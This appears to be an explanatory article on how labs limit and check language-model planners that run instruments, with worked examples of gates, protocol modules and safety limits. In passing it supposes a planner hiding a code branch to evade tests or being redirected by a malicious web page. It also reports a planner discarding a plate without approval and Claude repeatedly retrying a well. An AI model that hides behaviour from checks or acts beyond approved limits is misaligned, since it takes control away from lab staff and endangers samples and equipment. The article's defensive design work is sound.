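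They then gave the same data and prompt to their own system and three commercial models, four times each. The task was to estimate the exponent that describes how the light's brightness grows with excitation power. Their system returned 1.025 every time. GPT-5.5 gave values from 0.899 to 1.000 and changed its method between runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranged from 1.001 to 1.025. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed a unit conversion in all four runs and produced no valid result.

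This is good evidence that a fixed tool stops the method from drifting. It is weaker evidence against the models, because the tool contained the researcher's answers to 30 questions and the models had only an ordinary prompt. Adamidis and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one dataset and don't claim that generated code can never be reproducible. A repeatable method can also be wrong; if they had kept their first quality threshold, the tool would have applied the wrong threshold every time.

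A planner restricted to modules can still misread the request. In *From Research Question to Scientific Workflow* (2026), which covers computing jobs, a model turns a question into a structured form, for example by converting "European population" into the code EUR. The form fully determines the workflow, so if the model chose the wrong code, the software would run the wrong study.

The main scientific drawback is in exploratory work. Adamidis and colleagues expect little benefit from their approach when a researcher hasn't yet settled on a procedure, because there is nothing to put in the tool. A planner can't heat A3 slowly to avoid a side reaction until someone adds a heating rate to the module and tests it.

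### Choosing the next step within campaign limits

A planner with campaign limits uses the same modules but doesn't need a person to approve each call. If the yield at 60 °C is lower than at 50 °C, it can try 55 °C next, and it can stop when further runs seem pointless. The planner in the Toronto campaign had this kind of freedom. *EAA* (2026) describes a planner that makes such choices at X-ray beamlines. The planner is a model that takes images as well as text, and its tools scan the sample, move the stage and adjust the optics. A scan stays available after the call that produced it, so the planner can use it to decide where to move next.

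Campaign limits rule out some requests, such as an unapproved method or a twenty-first vial when the budget is 20, but they don't prevent a bad series of individually acceptable steps. Suppose vial A3 holds 500 microlitres and each sample takes 50. Every call is within range, but after eight samples the heater is warming a vial that has lost 80% of its liquid. People therefore have to set limits on totals as well as on single values, and the gate has to track those totals.

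A planner limited to a list of instruments may be unable to change methods when an unexpected result calls for it. If the product turns out to be sensitive to light, the planner can report that, but it can't switch to an instrument that isn't on the list. Some systems avoid this by letting language-model agents write a procedure, run it and revise it as measurements arrive. The finished experiment may then differ from the one a person read at the start.

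### Code that software checks before it runs

Coscientist and AILA both ran the code their models wrote. A more cautious laboratory lets the planner write a program but checks all of it before anything moves, as Pagel and colleagues do with procedures in XDL. The program can include loops and conditions, so it can respond to a measurement within seconds instead of waiting for another round of reasoning. People have to validate the permitted functions, the checker and any simulation it relies on. The checker can exclude unknown functions and unapproved devices, but a condition that depends on a sensor is much harder to judge in advance.

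Suppose the planner writes a loop that repeatedly raises the heater's setpoint by 5 °C while the sensor in A3 reads below 60 °C. Every function is on the allow-list and every increase is small. In simulation, the virtual sensor warms up and the loop ends, but on the bench the sensor has slipped out of the vial and keeps reading 25 °C. After 20 increases from 25 °C, the setpoint is 125 °C and the loop is still running. The parameter bounds have to apply to each command while the program runs, because checking the program's text beforehand can't reveal where the sensor is.

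How much a better model would help is open to dispute. Adamidis and colleagues cite tests by Vriza and colleagues at a national X-ray facility, in which models wrote code to operate the equipment. On the hardest task, GPT-4o-mini succeeded in none of its attempts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 25% and OpenAI's o3 in all of them. Adamidis and colleagues take this spread as proof that generating code is inherently volatile, but it is at least as natural to conclude that a strong enough model could do the task. Checking would still be necessary, because the faulty unit conversion that passed the schema at Ginkgo came from GPT-5, a model released after o3.

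### Direct settings and the Model Hardware Standard

With the widest access, the planner reads measurements from each device and writes settings to it. The Model Hardware Standard (MHS) is meant to provide this kind of access. Anthropic developed it from a collaboration with the Janelia Research Campus, a biomedical research centre in the United States, and opened the August 2026 preview to a first group of laboratories and manufacturers.

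An MHS driver reduces a device to simple commands, such as the read command "get temperature" and the write command "set temperature". The planner can send commands through MCP or a command line. It can also chain them in a code file when the work takes too long or happens too fast for it to reason about every step.

A planner can't learn how to handle an unfamiliar machine from its commands alone, because much of that knowledge is in paper manuals or in the operator's head. Users can add this knowledge, such as the weight of a robot arm, to the driver as tags in ordinary language, either by writing the tags themselves or by letting an AI agent interview them. The driver uses the tags to generate a reference file listing what the device can measure, what the planner can adjust and which safety limits the driver will enforce.

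The file contains both enforceable limits and guidance for the planner. The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* gives a robot arm's speed and angles as examples of limits, and a driver could refuse a command that exceeds them. The arm's weight only helps the planner decide how to move, since a driver can't enforce it. Anthropic's announcement doesn't list the enforced limits. *Holding the Light* (2026), from QuEra, a quantum-computing company in the preview, states that MHS enforces a device's declared bounds, interlocks and emergency stops at the hardware interface, independently of the model. In its press release, QuEra (2026) writes that agents operate within these limits "by default", which leaves open who can change the default.

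Outsiders couldn't check these statements when the preview opened. The most detailed second-hand account of the pilots, noze's *Model Hardware Standard*, is a technology company's blog post. It reports that no specification, conformance test or written security model was public on 29 August. Until a laboratory has tested its own driver, it should treat any tag that isn't a declared limit as advice. The file may include "Never spin this rotor with an odd number of tubes" even if nothing in the driver counts the tubes. Even an enforced limit may be wrong if somebody entered the wrong number, and a rule in driver software does not replace an interlock.

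Direct access prevents the fewest errors. The driver can reject malformed commands and values outside declared limits, but it has no fixed procedure to check commands against. People have to validate each device's limits and how devices can interfere with one another, since an arm moving at a permitted speed can still hit the closed door of a plate reader. Direct access rules out few experiments other than those that need a device without a programmable interface.

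The evidence from the pilots comes from Anthropic and its partners, all of whom have an interest in the standard's success. At Carnegie Mellon University, a planner ran a liquid handler, a plate reader, a robot arm and cameras. According to noze, the researchers induced six faults: a missing plate, a rotated plate, a busy reader, a disconnected camera, an unreachable device and an active emergency stop. The system blocked all six before any device moved. This is encouraging for state checks, but none of the faults was a well-formed command with a permitted but wrong value, which was the harder problem in AutoLabs.

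The same pilot shows that a planner with wide access can act on its own judgement even when nothing breaks. The planner was measuring how a response changed with dose. The first curve fit poorly because the highest concentration, 200 micrograms per millilitre, had saturated the reading. The planner discarded the plate, halved the top concentration and accepted the second result without asking anyone. A competent technician might do the same. But if plates are scarce or the sample is irreplaceable, a person should decide beforehand whether the planner may do this.

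At Genentech, a biotechnology company, Claude tuned the speeds at which a robot transferred water and a protein solution. The company's automation experts considered its values reasonable, according to noze. Then bubbles in the viscous protein solution triggered errors. R&D World reports that Claude misread the errors as software failures. It retried the same well with different parameters, which stirred up the liquid and made more bubbles. People had to explain to Claude that the problem was physical and that it should move to a clean well and mix less.

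Limits on flow rate wouldn't have helped if every retry stayed within them. A protocol module could have handled the problem, for example by allowing one retry and then requiring a new well. But whoever writes that module has to know about the bubbles, and Genentech learned how Claude would react by letting it try. The team later turned the lesson into reusable instructions for handling liquids.

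### When the planner's product is a script

QuEra used direct access to make something much narrower. Its quantum computers depend on lasers that hold a precise frequency. After a disturbance, a laser can settle at the wrong frequency and still appear stable. Correcting this took an expert 5 to 10 minutes. QuEra's engineers had spent two to three weeks writing a recovery script, but it handled only the failures they had anticipated.

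They then gave Claude access to a test laser through MHS, within limits people had set. According to noze, the work cycled through four roles, each filled by a fresh instance of Claude. One proposed an improvement, another wrote it into the script, a third ran it on the laser and the fourth read the results. QuEra's engineers set the scope, reviewed every step and decided what counted as proof.

The product was an ordinary program that runs without a language model. It reads the instruments, classifies the disturbance and chooses a recovery sequence. It reports success only if the signal is stable and an independent wavelength reading matches the target. In 700 trials, 100 for each of seven types of disturbance, it recovered the laser 695 times. QuEra traced the five misses to a single problem with the test equipment, and the program did not report success in any of them.

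With a fixed script, the laboratory has to trust the script rather than the planner's decisions during each run. The team can read all of it and test the exact version that will run, and the same readings will lead to the same action next month. A malicious web page can't redirect the script, and it won't take unplanned steps after an error. In effect, the planner has written a protocol module with no parameters, so the operator or another planner can only ask for the laser to be relocked.

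Tests are also more informative about a script than about a planner, because the script doesn't change between trials. The most useful result for safety is that the script never reported a wrong lock as a success in 700 trials. When a failure doesn't occur in *n* independent trials, its true rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Here that limit is about 0.4%, but it applies only to disturbances like the ones the team induced. The laser also lost its frequency 43 times on its own, and the script recovered it every time. By the same rule, that can't rule out a failure rate as high as about 7% for natural disturbances.

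Like the script it replaced, the new script can respond only to conditions that its code distinguishes. If QuEra changes the laser, somebody has to repeat the tests. If the planner might be working against the laboratory, people need to read the code as well as test it, because the planner could hide a branch that runs only in circumstances the tests don't include. The script should also run under the same enforced limits as the planner that wrote it.

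Most of the physical risk moves to the development phase, when Claude was experimenting on roughly $0.7 million of hardware. QuEra handled this risk with a dedicated test system. It still keeps Claude in the loop for a second workflow, which tunes twelve settings that affect the laser's noise.

### Deciding between narrow and wide access

Narrow access limits how much a laboratory has to validate. Nobody can test every program that GPT-5 might write, but Ginkgo's staff could test one workflow and list the rules for a valid plate. If the form has no field for moving an arm, the planner can't use it to move one, whether it is confused, misled by a web page or trying to cause harm. A laboratory can also replace the model without validating the hardware path again. GPT-5 beat a published record while choosing the contents of only 11 microlitres of each reaction, which is evidence against the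 usual objection that so little freedom would stifle discovery.

The argument for wider access is that a fixed workflow handles only the problems its designers foresaw. A planner that can only submit designs, for example, can't turn off a heater when it detects smoke. Automata (2026) points out that an error during an overnight cell culture can ruin an experiment and set work back by months. The company says it has demonstrated recovery through MHS without a person's help, though it sells laboratory automation and is describing its own product. Wider access can also reveal problems that experts miss. QuEra's specialist had tuned the laser by hand and left a source of noise that didn't show on the instruments people normally watch. Claude's settings suppressed that noise about a thousandfold, because its procedure measured the whole noise spectrum after each change.

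The case for narrow access is stronger for most routine work, partly because the best results supporting wide access didn't need unlimited freedom. QuEra's tuning required about 12,500 evaluations but varied only twelve settings, so a module with twelve bounded parameters could allow the same search. Wide access also doesn't remove the need for human supervision. noze reports that in QuEra's pilot, Claude often stopped to ask for confirmation before steps it judged slightly risky, and some experiments waited all night for an answer.

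A laboratory can also vary the planner's access by type of operation. It can let the planner read nearly all measurements and stop any device that is safe to stop, while restricting what it can start or change. Reading is usually easier to permit than control, but it can still do harm because repeated imaging can bleach a fluorescent sample.

The best guide to granting write access is whether the laboratory can undo the result. QuEra's software could detect a setting that made the laser lose its lock and restore the previous setting, so running thousands of trials was reasonable. Genentech's robot couldn't remove the bubbles from the well. For a step that can't be undone, the planner should either have a module with a tested response to failure or practise on water and spare protein before it handles an important sample.

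## Writing protocol modules and setting their limits

When a planner can act only through protocol modules, the people who write the modules make most of the safety decisions. The planner still chooses an amount or a temperature, but the module writers have already set the maximum and decided what the hardware should do if a pump stops halfway.

Consider an invented module that adds a reactive reagent to a stirred flask of solvent. The reaction gives off heat, which cold water carries away through a jacket around the flask. The planner would request an addition like this:

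`add_reagent(flask="R1", amount_mol=0.10, over_min=10)`

### What a module declares

The call has only three inputs, but the module needs a longer specification because a gate can enforce only what somebody has written down. A first version might look like this:

| Part | `add_reagent`, version 1.0 |
|---|---|
| Inputs and units | Flask, amount in moles, duration in minutes |
| Ranges | 0.01 to 0.10 mol, over 10 to 60 minutes |
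| Preconditions | The flask holds 0.20 kg of solvent at 20 to 30 °C, the stirrer is turning and cooling water is flowing |
| Expected end state | The pump has delivered the full amount and the flask is at 20 to 30 °C |
| Behaviour on failure | Stop the pump, keep stirring and cooling, alert a person and don't retry |
| Tested with | One type of flask, one reagent at one concentration, one version of the pump's firmware, one laboratory |

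A module's ranges should come from what the laboratory has tested, which is usually less than the hardware can do. A pump might be able to deliver a mole of reagent in a minute, for example, when the laboratory has tested only slower additions. *Digitization and validation of a chemical synthesis literature database in the ChemPU* (Rohrbach, Šiaučiulis and colleagues, 2022) describes a system using XDL, the chemical description language, in which the hardware graph holds each device's temperature limits and a separate file holds the procedure. The graph's limit for a hotplate protects only the hotplate, so a limit that protects the reaction mixture has to go in the module.

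Zhang and colleagues propose a similar split. The general description of a role such as "heater" includes its safe ranges, while the adapter for a particular device specifies its software version, whether it is connected and which actions it can reverse. A call goes ahead only if it satisfies both.

Their design also separates three device replies. "Accepted" means the command has entered the device's queue, "completed" means the command's completion condition is true, and "failed" means the device or its connection can't finish the job. If `add_reagent` treated "accepted" as "completed", the next step could start while most of the reagent was still in the pump.

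Module authors also have to mark irreversible operations, such as adding a reagent, so that the software can require a higher level of approval or forbid automatic retries. If the pump delivers 0.10 mol and its reply gets lost, an automatic retry will double the dose.

### Bench trials and version numbers

A written specification has to be run to confirm that it works. Rohrbach and colleagues translated 103 published reactions into XDL and ran many of them on their robots. After each run they measured the product's yield and purity, and if the result was poor they changed the procedure and ran it again. Their database marks each entry as translated, validated or failed, and 53 were validated by the time they published. It also keeps earlier versions, including ones that ended in a blocked tube or an emulsion that wouldn't separate, because comparing them with the successful version can show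 which settings matter.

Many of the reactions came from *Organic Syntheses*, a journal that has independent chemists repeat each procedure before publishing it. Even these procedures needed some development before a robot could run them. A chemist reading the journal fills in missing details without thinking, but whoever writes a module has to find them and write them down.

One successful run is weak evidence that the next will succeed. Rohrbach and colleagues repeated one validated procedure 12 times, and it worked in 10. In the other two runs, the robot misjudged the boundary between two layers of liquid. The successful runs gave consistent yields, averaging 94% and never falling below 89%. But with only 12 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is wide, from about 2% to 48%. The group writes that later users with compatible hardware can expect identical results. The repeat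 test supports that claim for runs that finish, but it doesn't show that nearly all runs will finish.

XDL procedures are much longer than `add_reagent`, averaging 20 high-level steps that expand into 266 device operations. A short module is easier to repeat many times, but the laboratory also has to test it across its ranges, including the extremes, where trouble is more likely. `add_reagent` has two numerical settings, so it has four combinations of lowest and highest values. A module with six such settings has 64, and running each three times would take 192 trials.

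The trials should also include failures. With water in place of the reagent, somebody can unplug the pump halfway through, shut off the cooling water or disconnect the thermometer, then check that the module responds as specified.

When the trials succeed, the laboratory fixes the module's contents and gives it a version number. The number has to cover the conditions of the trials as well as the code, because a change in any of them can make the results irrelevant:

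- **Labware.** A flask twice as large in every dimension holds eight times as much liquid but has only four times the wall area, so each litre loses heat half as fast. Rohrbach and colleagues name heat transfer among the constraints on scaling a procedure up or down.
- **Reagent.** If a supplier sells the reagent at twice the concentration and nobody updates the module, the pump will deliver 0.20 mol when the planner asks for 0.10.
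- **Firmware.** After an update, the pump might resume an interrupted dose when the power returns, where the old version waited for a new command.
- **Site.** Another laboratory may have warmer cooling water, or longer tubing that holds back part of the dose.

Not every change requires repeating all the trials. A replacement pump may need only delivery tests, while a new reagent requires another review of the chemistry. Zhang and colleagues similarly note that when one device replaces another in the same role, the planner's request can stay the same, but the new device's calibration, delays and physical limits still need compatibility tests.

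The gate can enforce some of this by comparing the firmware versions that devices report with the module's list and refusing the call if they differ. It can't detect a flask that somebody swapped by hand, so the laboratory needs a barcode or a person to check for that.

### Four meanings of "validated"

"Validated" can mean that a procedure parses, that the hardware can run it, that it has run correctly before, or that it is safe for the substances in the flask. Passing one of these tests doesn't imply passing the next. The table shows how each test applies to `add_reagent`.

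| Meaning of "validated" | A request that passes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| It parses | 0.10 mol over 0.01 minutes, before anyone set ranges | No pump in the laboratory can deliver that fast |
| The hardware can run it | 0.10 mol over 10 minutes | The reagent is thick and blocks the tube |
| It has run correctly before | The same request, after 20 good trials | Each trial had one addition, and the planner now wants three |
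| It is safe for these substances | The same request, with a calculation of the heat | The calculation holds only for these substances and amounts |

#### It parses

CLAIRify, a system from the University of Toronto, checks the form of procedures written by a language model. In *Errors are Useful Prompts*, Skreta, Yoshikawa and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3 translate written chemistry procedures into XDL. The prompt included a description of the language, because GPT-3 produced no XDL without one. A rule-based verifier then checks whether the text parses, whether each action exists and has the properties it needs, and whether the plan defines all its equipment and reagents. If the verifier finds errors, the software sends GPT-3 the faulty plan and a list of the errors, and GPT-3 tries again, up to ten times.

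This produced valid XDL for 105 of 108 organic chemistry procedures, compared with 92 for an older rule-based translator. CLAIRify also succeeded with all 40 instructions in a set of simple kitchen-chemistry tasks, while the older program succeeded with none. GPT-3 needed the error messages to correct its plans. In a test on ten procedures, it fixed none when the software reported only that the plan was wrong, 30% when it received the list of errors without the plan, and all of them when it received both.

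Nearly all of the 642 errors that the verifier caught in the organic procedures were errors in using the language, such as a missing property or an action that XDL doesn't have. Only 15 concerned undefined equipment or reagents. For the kitchen experiments, Skreta and colleagues also supplied a list of the robot's equipment, and undefined items then made up 47 of 116 errors. So even a simple verifier can catch more practical mistakes if it has facts about the laboratory.

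The valid plans still contained mistakes. When a procedure called for heating at the boiling point until the solution turned white, GPT-3 entered "boiling point" as the temperature and "until it becomes white" as the time, and the verifier accepted both. Some plans used a vessel twice without washing it, and others gave quantities without units. Chemists preferred CLAIRify's plan to the older program's in 75 of the 108 cases and the older one in 13, mainly because CLAIRify left out fewer steps. But CLAIRify's plans contained more wrong actions, even though a higher share of them were valid XDL.

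#### The hardware can run it

A plan can parse correctly and still include a step that the robot can't perform. Yoshikawa, Skreta and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Large language models for chemistry robotics*, the longer account of CLAIRify, that the verifier doesn't consider the robot's body or what is on the bench around it. They therefore pass each plan to a motion planner, conventional software that looks for movements that avoid collisions and don't spill the liquid. Planning under these constraints succeeded 84% of the time with a seven-axis arm and 97% of the time after they added an eighth axis.

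Even a movement that works is not exact, so a limit on an amount has to leave room for error. The robot's pours were off by an average of 8.1% for water and 8.8% for salt, compared with 81.4% and 24.1% for the baseline method.

The pipeline in *Verification and execution of the scientific literature via chemputation* combines several of these checks. Its parser reports all errors of form at once and also looks for poorly defined units, which CLAIRify misses. Next, a language model compares the XDL with the original text to find missing or misplaced steps. Finally, a simulation maps the procedure onto the laboratory's platform and catches settings that the devices can't reach, such as an invalid temperature or stirring speed. GPT-4o gets up to six attempts to produce XDL that passes all three stages.

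Pagel and colleagues tested the pipeline on 150 procedures sampled from the same organic set. GPT-4o produced valid XDL for 149 of them, and 142 also passed the comparison and the simulation. Checking only the form would therefore have let through seven procedures that the later stages rejected. Pagel and colleagues describe the 142 as accurate and executable, but they also state that the checks guarantee neither completeness nor accuracy. The second statement is safer to rely on, partly because GPT-4o is checking its own work.

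#### It has run correctly before

Pagel and colleagues also carried out six of the generated syntheses, four on a Chemputer and two on a commercial liquid-handling robot. Five gave their product. The sixth, which makes a sugar derivative, converted none of the starting material. The published text called for 30 rounds of extraction, and GPT-4o had changed this to three because 30 looked like a misprint. To rule out this change as the cause, a chemist repeated the synthesis following the published text closely, but it still failed. The group concluded that nobody could reproduce it without substantial changes. Software checks could not have caught this because the fault was probably in the original paper.

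The other syntheses worked, but GPT-4o had to fill in details that the original texts left open and replace instructions that the robot couldn't follow. One text called for lifting the flask halfway out of a hot oil bath, so GPT-4o lowered the temperature from 65 °C to 50 °C instead. Another called for adding a solution dropwise, and GPT-4o specified a transfer over ten minutes. Chemists often add a reagent dropwise to control the heat, so a module's author should treat such a substitution as a safety decision and test it.

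#### It is safe for these substances

A procedure can also pass its checks while specifying conditions that are wrong for the chemicals. Pagel and colleagues tested how much the pipeline depended on its reference material by removing the earlier examples, the chemists' notes on ambiguous wording and the chemical data. GPT-4o still produced valid XDL for 98.7% of 75 procedures, but the share that passed every stage fell from 93.3% to 85.3%. One procedure that passed set too high a temperature for boiling a methanol solution under reflux, in which a condenser returns the vapour to the flask. Methanol boils at about 65 °C, but a laboratory heater can go well above that, so the simulation didn't catch the error.

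Rohrbach and colleagues suggest that users can extend a validated procedure by changing the starting materials and adjusting settings such as temperature or time. They made four related compounds this way from a single procedure. The approach is useful, but a new mixture may release more heat than the old one or give off a gas. It needs its own hazard assessment, even if the original procedure passed bench trials and the robot's movements are the same.

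### Separate ranges and joint limits

Part of that assessment can become a limit that the gate enforces. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a theoretical framework for setting safety boundaries in self-driving laboratories, provides a general way to write one. It represents the laboratory's current state as a list of numbers, *x*, which includes temperatures, pressures, stocks of material and how far each procedure has progressed. Each safety requirement becomes a function *c*ᵢ(*x*) that is zero or negative when the laboratory meets it. The permitted states form the constraint set

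*C* = {*x* : *c*ᵢ(*x*) ≤ 0 for every *i*}.

For a maximum temperature of 70 °C, for example, the function is *T* − 70, where *T* is the temperature in °C. The laboratory has to meet all the requirements simultaneously.

The ranges in a module's specification are the simplest limits because each applies to one setting, whereas a joint limit applies to two or more. Suppose the reagent in `add_reagent` releases 100 kJ per mole as it reacts. The solvent starts at 25 °C, boils at 80 °C and needs 2.0 kJ per kilogram to warm by 1 K. The laboratory sets a ceiling of 70 °C and cautiously assumes that the cooling has failed and all the heat stays in the solvent.

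Suppose the planner may also choose any amount of solvent from 0.10 to 0.20 kg. Adding 0.10 mol releases 10 kJ, which warms 0.20 kg of solvent by 25 K, to 50 °C, and stays below the ceiling. The same heat warms 0.10 kg by 50 K, to 75 °C, which is over the ceiling even though 0.10 mol and 0.10 kg are both within their allowed ranges.

Tighter ranges would solve this problem but block many harmless requests. If the planner could never add more than 0.09 mol of reagent, even the smallest amount of solvent would stay at or below 70 °C, but 0.20 kg of solvent could safely take twice as much reagent. A joint limit allows more reagent when there is more solvent to absorb the heat.

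### Why three permitted calls can boil the solvent

Version 1.0 of `add_reagent` avoids that combination by fixing the solvent at 0.20 kg. Warming this much solvent by 1 K takes 0.20 × 2.0 = 0.40 kJ, so a single full call can't heat the solvent past 50 °C. The module's author might reasonably conclude that 0.10 mol is a safe maximum.

If the reaction is slow to begin, the reagent from the first call sits unreacted in the flask and the thermometer still reads 25 °C. The module reports success because the pump has delivered the full amount and the temperature is in the expected range. The preconditions for another call are also met, and a planner that detects no reaction might well add more reagent.

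| Full calls, with nothing yet reacted | Unreacted reagent | Heat it can still release | Calculated temperature if it all reacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 mol | 10 kJ | 50 °C |
| 2 | 0.20 mol | 20 kJ | 75 °C |
| 3 | 0.30 mol | 30 kJ | 100 °C |

At ordinary pressure, the solvent would start to boil at 80 °C, so the flask wouldn't reach 100 °C. The remaining 8 kJ would turn some of the solvent into vapour, which could build up pressure in a closed flask or carry hot solvent out of an open one. Neither twenty successful trials with one addition each nor a perfect check of each call's range would have revealed this.

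The gate therefore needs a limit on total unreacted reagent. Warming the solvent by 45 K, from 25 °C to the ceiling, takes 45 × 0.40 = 18 kJ. At 100 kJ per mole, 0.18 mol of reagent releases this much heat. The first full call leaves 0.10 mol in the flask, which is within the limit. A second would raise the total to 0.20 mol, so the gate blocks it until the laboratory has confirmed that at least 0.02 mol has reacted and the flask is back at 25 °C.

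The limit also depends on the temperature. If *n* is the number of moles of unreacted reagent, including the amount in the new request, the joint limit is

*T* + 250*n* − 70 ≤ 0,

because each mole could warm this flask by 100 ÷ 0.40 = 250 K. Suppose the first dose has reacted completely but the cooling has failed, so the flask is at 50 °C. There is no unreacted reagent left, but there is room for only 0.08 mol more, and a full call has to wait until the flask cools to 45 °C.

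*Safe-SDL* draws a related distinction between being within the limits now and being able to stay there. A flask at 25 °C with 0.30 mol of unreacted reagent meets the temperature limit now, but it may be impossible to keep it there. The framework proposes a controller that continuously makes the smallest correction needed to keep the laboratory within its limits. This assumes that the available controls are strong enough, which is doubtful here. No command can remove the reagent once it is in the flask, and the cooling may be too weak for a sudden reaction, so the best time to enforce this limit is before the pump starts.

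### Keeping track of the laboratory's state

A gate that enforces this limit needs to keep its own running total of the reagent. It should add each dose when it accepts the request, before the pump delivers anything. Otherwise, two requests that arrive close together could both pass because the gate would check the second without counting the first. If a command times out, the gate should count the full dose as delivered until a measurement shows otherwise.

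The laboratory also has to decide what counts as confirmation that the reagent has reacted. Analyzing a small sample, or measuring how much heat the cooling water has carried away, would be better than relying on the pump's "completed" message, a fixed wait or temperature alone. The pump's message only confirms delivery, and a fixed wait isn't enough if the reaction can stall. Temperature alone can mislead because good cooling hides the heat. If the result of the chosen check doesn't arrive, a gate that fails closed continues to count all the reagent as unreacted. These changes alter both the preconditions and the expected end state, so the module becomes version 2.0 and needs new trials.

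Limits that depend on state and history also catch ordinary mistakes. In Liu and colleagues' Toronto campaign, all 12 refusals depended on what had already happened or what the laboratory was doing at the time. Besides the repeated calls and the samples already in the queue, two requests came while another session was using the instrument, and one came when its queue of 20 runs was full. None of the 12 involved an out-of-range value or an unapproved method, so a gate that checked only each request's values would have missed them all.

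The 0.18 mol limit depends on the accuracy of the values used to calculate it. The 10 K margin between the temperature ceiling and the boiling point gives some protection against delivery errors. If the pump delivered 8% too much, which is about the average error in the robot's pours, 0.18 mol would become 0.194 mol and the calculated temperature would be about 74 °C. Individual errors can be larger than the average, but the pump would have to deliver over 22% too much before the solvent boiled.

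The margin doesn't cover chemistry that the calculation leaves out. For example, the mixture might start to decompose at 60 °C and release more heat, which would make the ceiling too high. The reaction might also produce a gas, which would require a pressure limit too. Zhang and colleagues accept that hazards outside a gate's specification require separate controls and a person's approval. The heat figure also applies to only one reagent. If the laboratory switches to a reagent that releases 200 kJ per mole and nobody updates the module, the gate will still allow 0.18 mol, which would bring the calculated temperature to 115 °C.

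## Authorising campaigns and individual requests

A tested module with good limits can still run on the wrong samples, or forty times in a row. Someone has to decide what the planner may do in each campaign, and the gate has to check each request against that decision. Liu and colleagues built software for both tasks in Toronto and tried it on a real campaign.

The instrument was a liquid chromatograph connected to a mass spectrometer. It separates the substances in a small sample and measures the masses of their molecules. The goal was to find which oxidant produces the most azo dye from p-toluidine, a simple aromatic compound. The planner, which ran on Claude Opus 5 in the later simulated campaigns, proposed six oxidant systems at four amounts each, plus four controls. Chemists reviewed the design, and people filled the 28 wells by hand. The planner could then choose which well to inject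 next, interpret the result and rank the oxidants. It couldn't start a reaction, so its worst likely mistakes were a wasted run and a wrong conclusion.

### From a chemist's message to an injection

Before a campaign starts, someone registers the plate. Each well gets a sample record listing its position and contents, and the software will not run a well without one.

The planner then turns the chemist's requirements into draft campaign limits covering the objective, the quantity to measure, the instrument method, the injection volume, the number of injections and the permitted wells. The software checks the method against what the instrument accepts, so an invalid method never reaches the reviewer. An approval card then appears in the project's chat room with Approve and Deny buttons. If the researcher denies the plan, it stays a draft and the planner can revise it. If the researcher approves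 it, the planner can submit one well after another without further approval.

Work can start only when the card is approved and the researcher has turned on a separate switch labelled "Agent execution". Separating the two is sensible because the card sets out what the planner may do, while the switch controls whether it may act now. A researcher can turn the switch off when a colleague needs the instrument, without discarding the approved limits.

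Suppose the planner now asks to inject well E4. The request passes through four sets of checks:

1. Software in the planner's own process checks the arguments, the switch and the emergency stop. It also checks that the campaign permits E4, that E4 isn't already in the queue, that some of the budget remains and that the method matches the approved one.
2. The backend, which manages the laboratory's records, confirms that the sample exists and belongs to a project the researcher may use. It creates a measurement record before the job enters the queue, so even a failed run leaves a trace.
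3. A service on the instrument's computer obtains a claim, which is a temporary exclusive right to use the instrument. It also checks the method against an allow-list, the space in the queue and the state of the instrument.
4. Immediately after submission, the software asks for the job's status, so the planner gets an error message if the run didn't start.

When the run ends, a small program called the watcher copies the result into the project room and starts a new turn for the planner. The planner rereads the saved state each time instead of relying on the earlier conversation, so the campaign can continue after a restart.

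One weakness of this arrangement is that the planner drafts the limits that will later restrict it. The objective on the approval card is the planner's version of the researcher's request, and a hurried reviewer could approve an extra well or a larger volume without noticing. A laboratory can reduce this risk by setting fixed caps that no approval card can exceed. The reviewer should also compare the card with the original request, not with the planner's explanation of it.

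### Why some checks run on the instrument's computer

The server that runs the planner can't always detect what the instrument is doing, because people also use the instrument directly through the manufacturer's software, and those runs don't pass through the planner's process. At the end of the Toronto campaign, for example, the researcher asked to rerun two failed wells, and the planner resubmitted one of them, B2. The service on the instrument's computer refused the request because someone was operating the instrument directly.

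Timing is another reason, because two planners can both find the instrument free and then both submit a job. The check and the reservation have to happen together, in a place that every automated request passes through. The claim does this by giving the instrument to one session and refusing the other.

Checks on the instrument's computer also keep working if the planner's process develops a fault or someone tampers with it. But in Toronto they would protect only some of the limits. The service there enforces the method list, the claim and the queue, while the planner's process checks the injection budget and the list of permitted wells. A corrupted process could therefore keep running an approved method on wells that nobody had approved, as long as they existed in the project's records. The service could enforce these limits too if it held its own copy of the permitted wells and counted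 the injections itself.

Möller, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *La Agente Óptima*, describe a planner for a robot that runs reactions in continuous flow. Their gate runs on the robot's own computer. It allows only one active campaign, rejects requests that conflict with the robot's recorded state and checks the conditions against the robot's currently reported capabilities. A technician also has to log in on site and certify the vial layout before any chemistry starts, because software can check that A3 is a permitted vial but somebody has to look at the rack to confirm that it holds the right liquid.

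### What the Toronto checks refused

The table sorts the 12 refusals, out of 465 tool calls, by reason.

| Reason for refusal | Number | Where the check ran |
|---|---|---|
| Identical repeat of an earlier call | 3 | Planner's process |
| Well already in the queue | 3 | Planner's process |
| Campaign already created | 2 | Planner's process |
| "Agent execution" switched off | 1 | Planner's process |
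| Another session using the instrument | 2 | Instrument's computer |
| Queue of 20 runs full | 1 | Instrument's computer |

No request used an unapproved method, and the campaign stayed within its injection budget. When the switch was off, the planner posted its request in the project room for the researcher to review, as the designers intended.

Eleven of the 12 refusals concerned coordination, meaning duplicate work or a shared instrument. Without these checks, the planner might have wasted injections, fallen into a loop of resubmissions or competed with another session. The other refusal, which occurred with the switch off, concerned permission. These results are useful evidence that the gate can prevent coordination errors, but they provide very little evidence about whether it would stop a hazardous command. The planner was choosing among wells that people had already filled, with a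 method that the campaign had locked, so it had hardly any way to request something dangerous.

Comparing refusals with all 465 tool calls also makes them look rarer than they were, because many calls only read files or analysed data. The planner was refused 10 times when it tried to submit a well, and it successfully submitted 31 injections before and during the campaign, so roughly a quarter of its attempts to use the instrument were refused. All 12 refusals occurred in the first 52 minutes, while the researcher was still setting up.

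The campaign gave usable data for 26 of the 28 wells, and potassium permanganate was clearly the best oxidant. The best wells for three other systems produced only about 7% to 8% as much dye, too close to rank the three against each other. Three chemists agreed with the planner's identification of the product, and a sample of the dye that the group made separately confirmed it. However, the group tested each condition in only one well, so the ranking rests on unrepeated reactions.

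### Raising the injection limit from 20 to 30

About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher decided to measure every well and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went directly into the campaign record, bypassing the approval step. Liu and colleagues report this as a limitation of their design.

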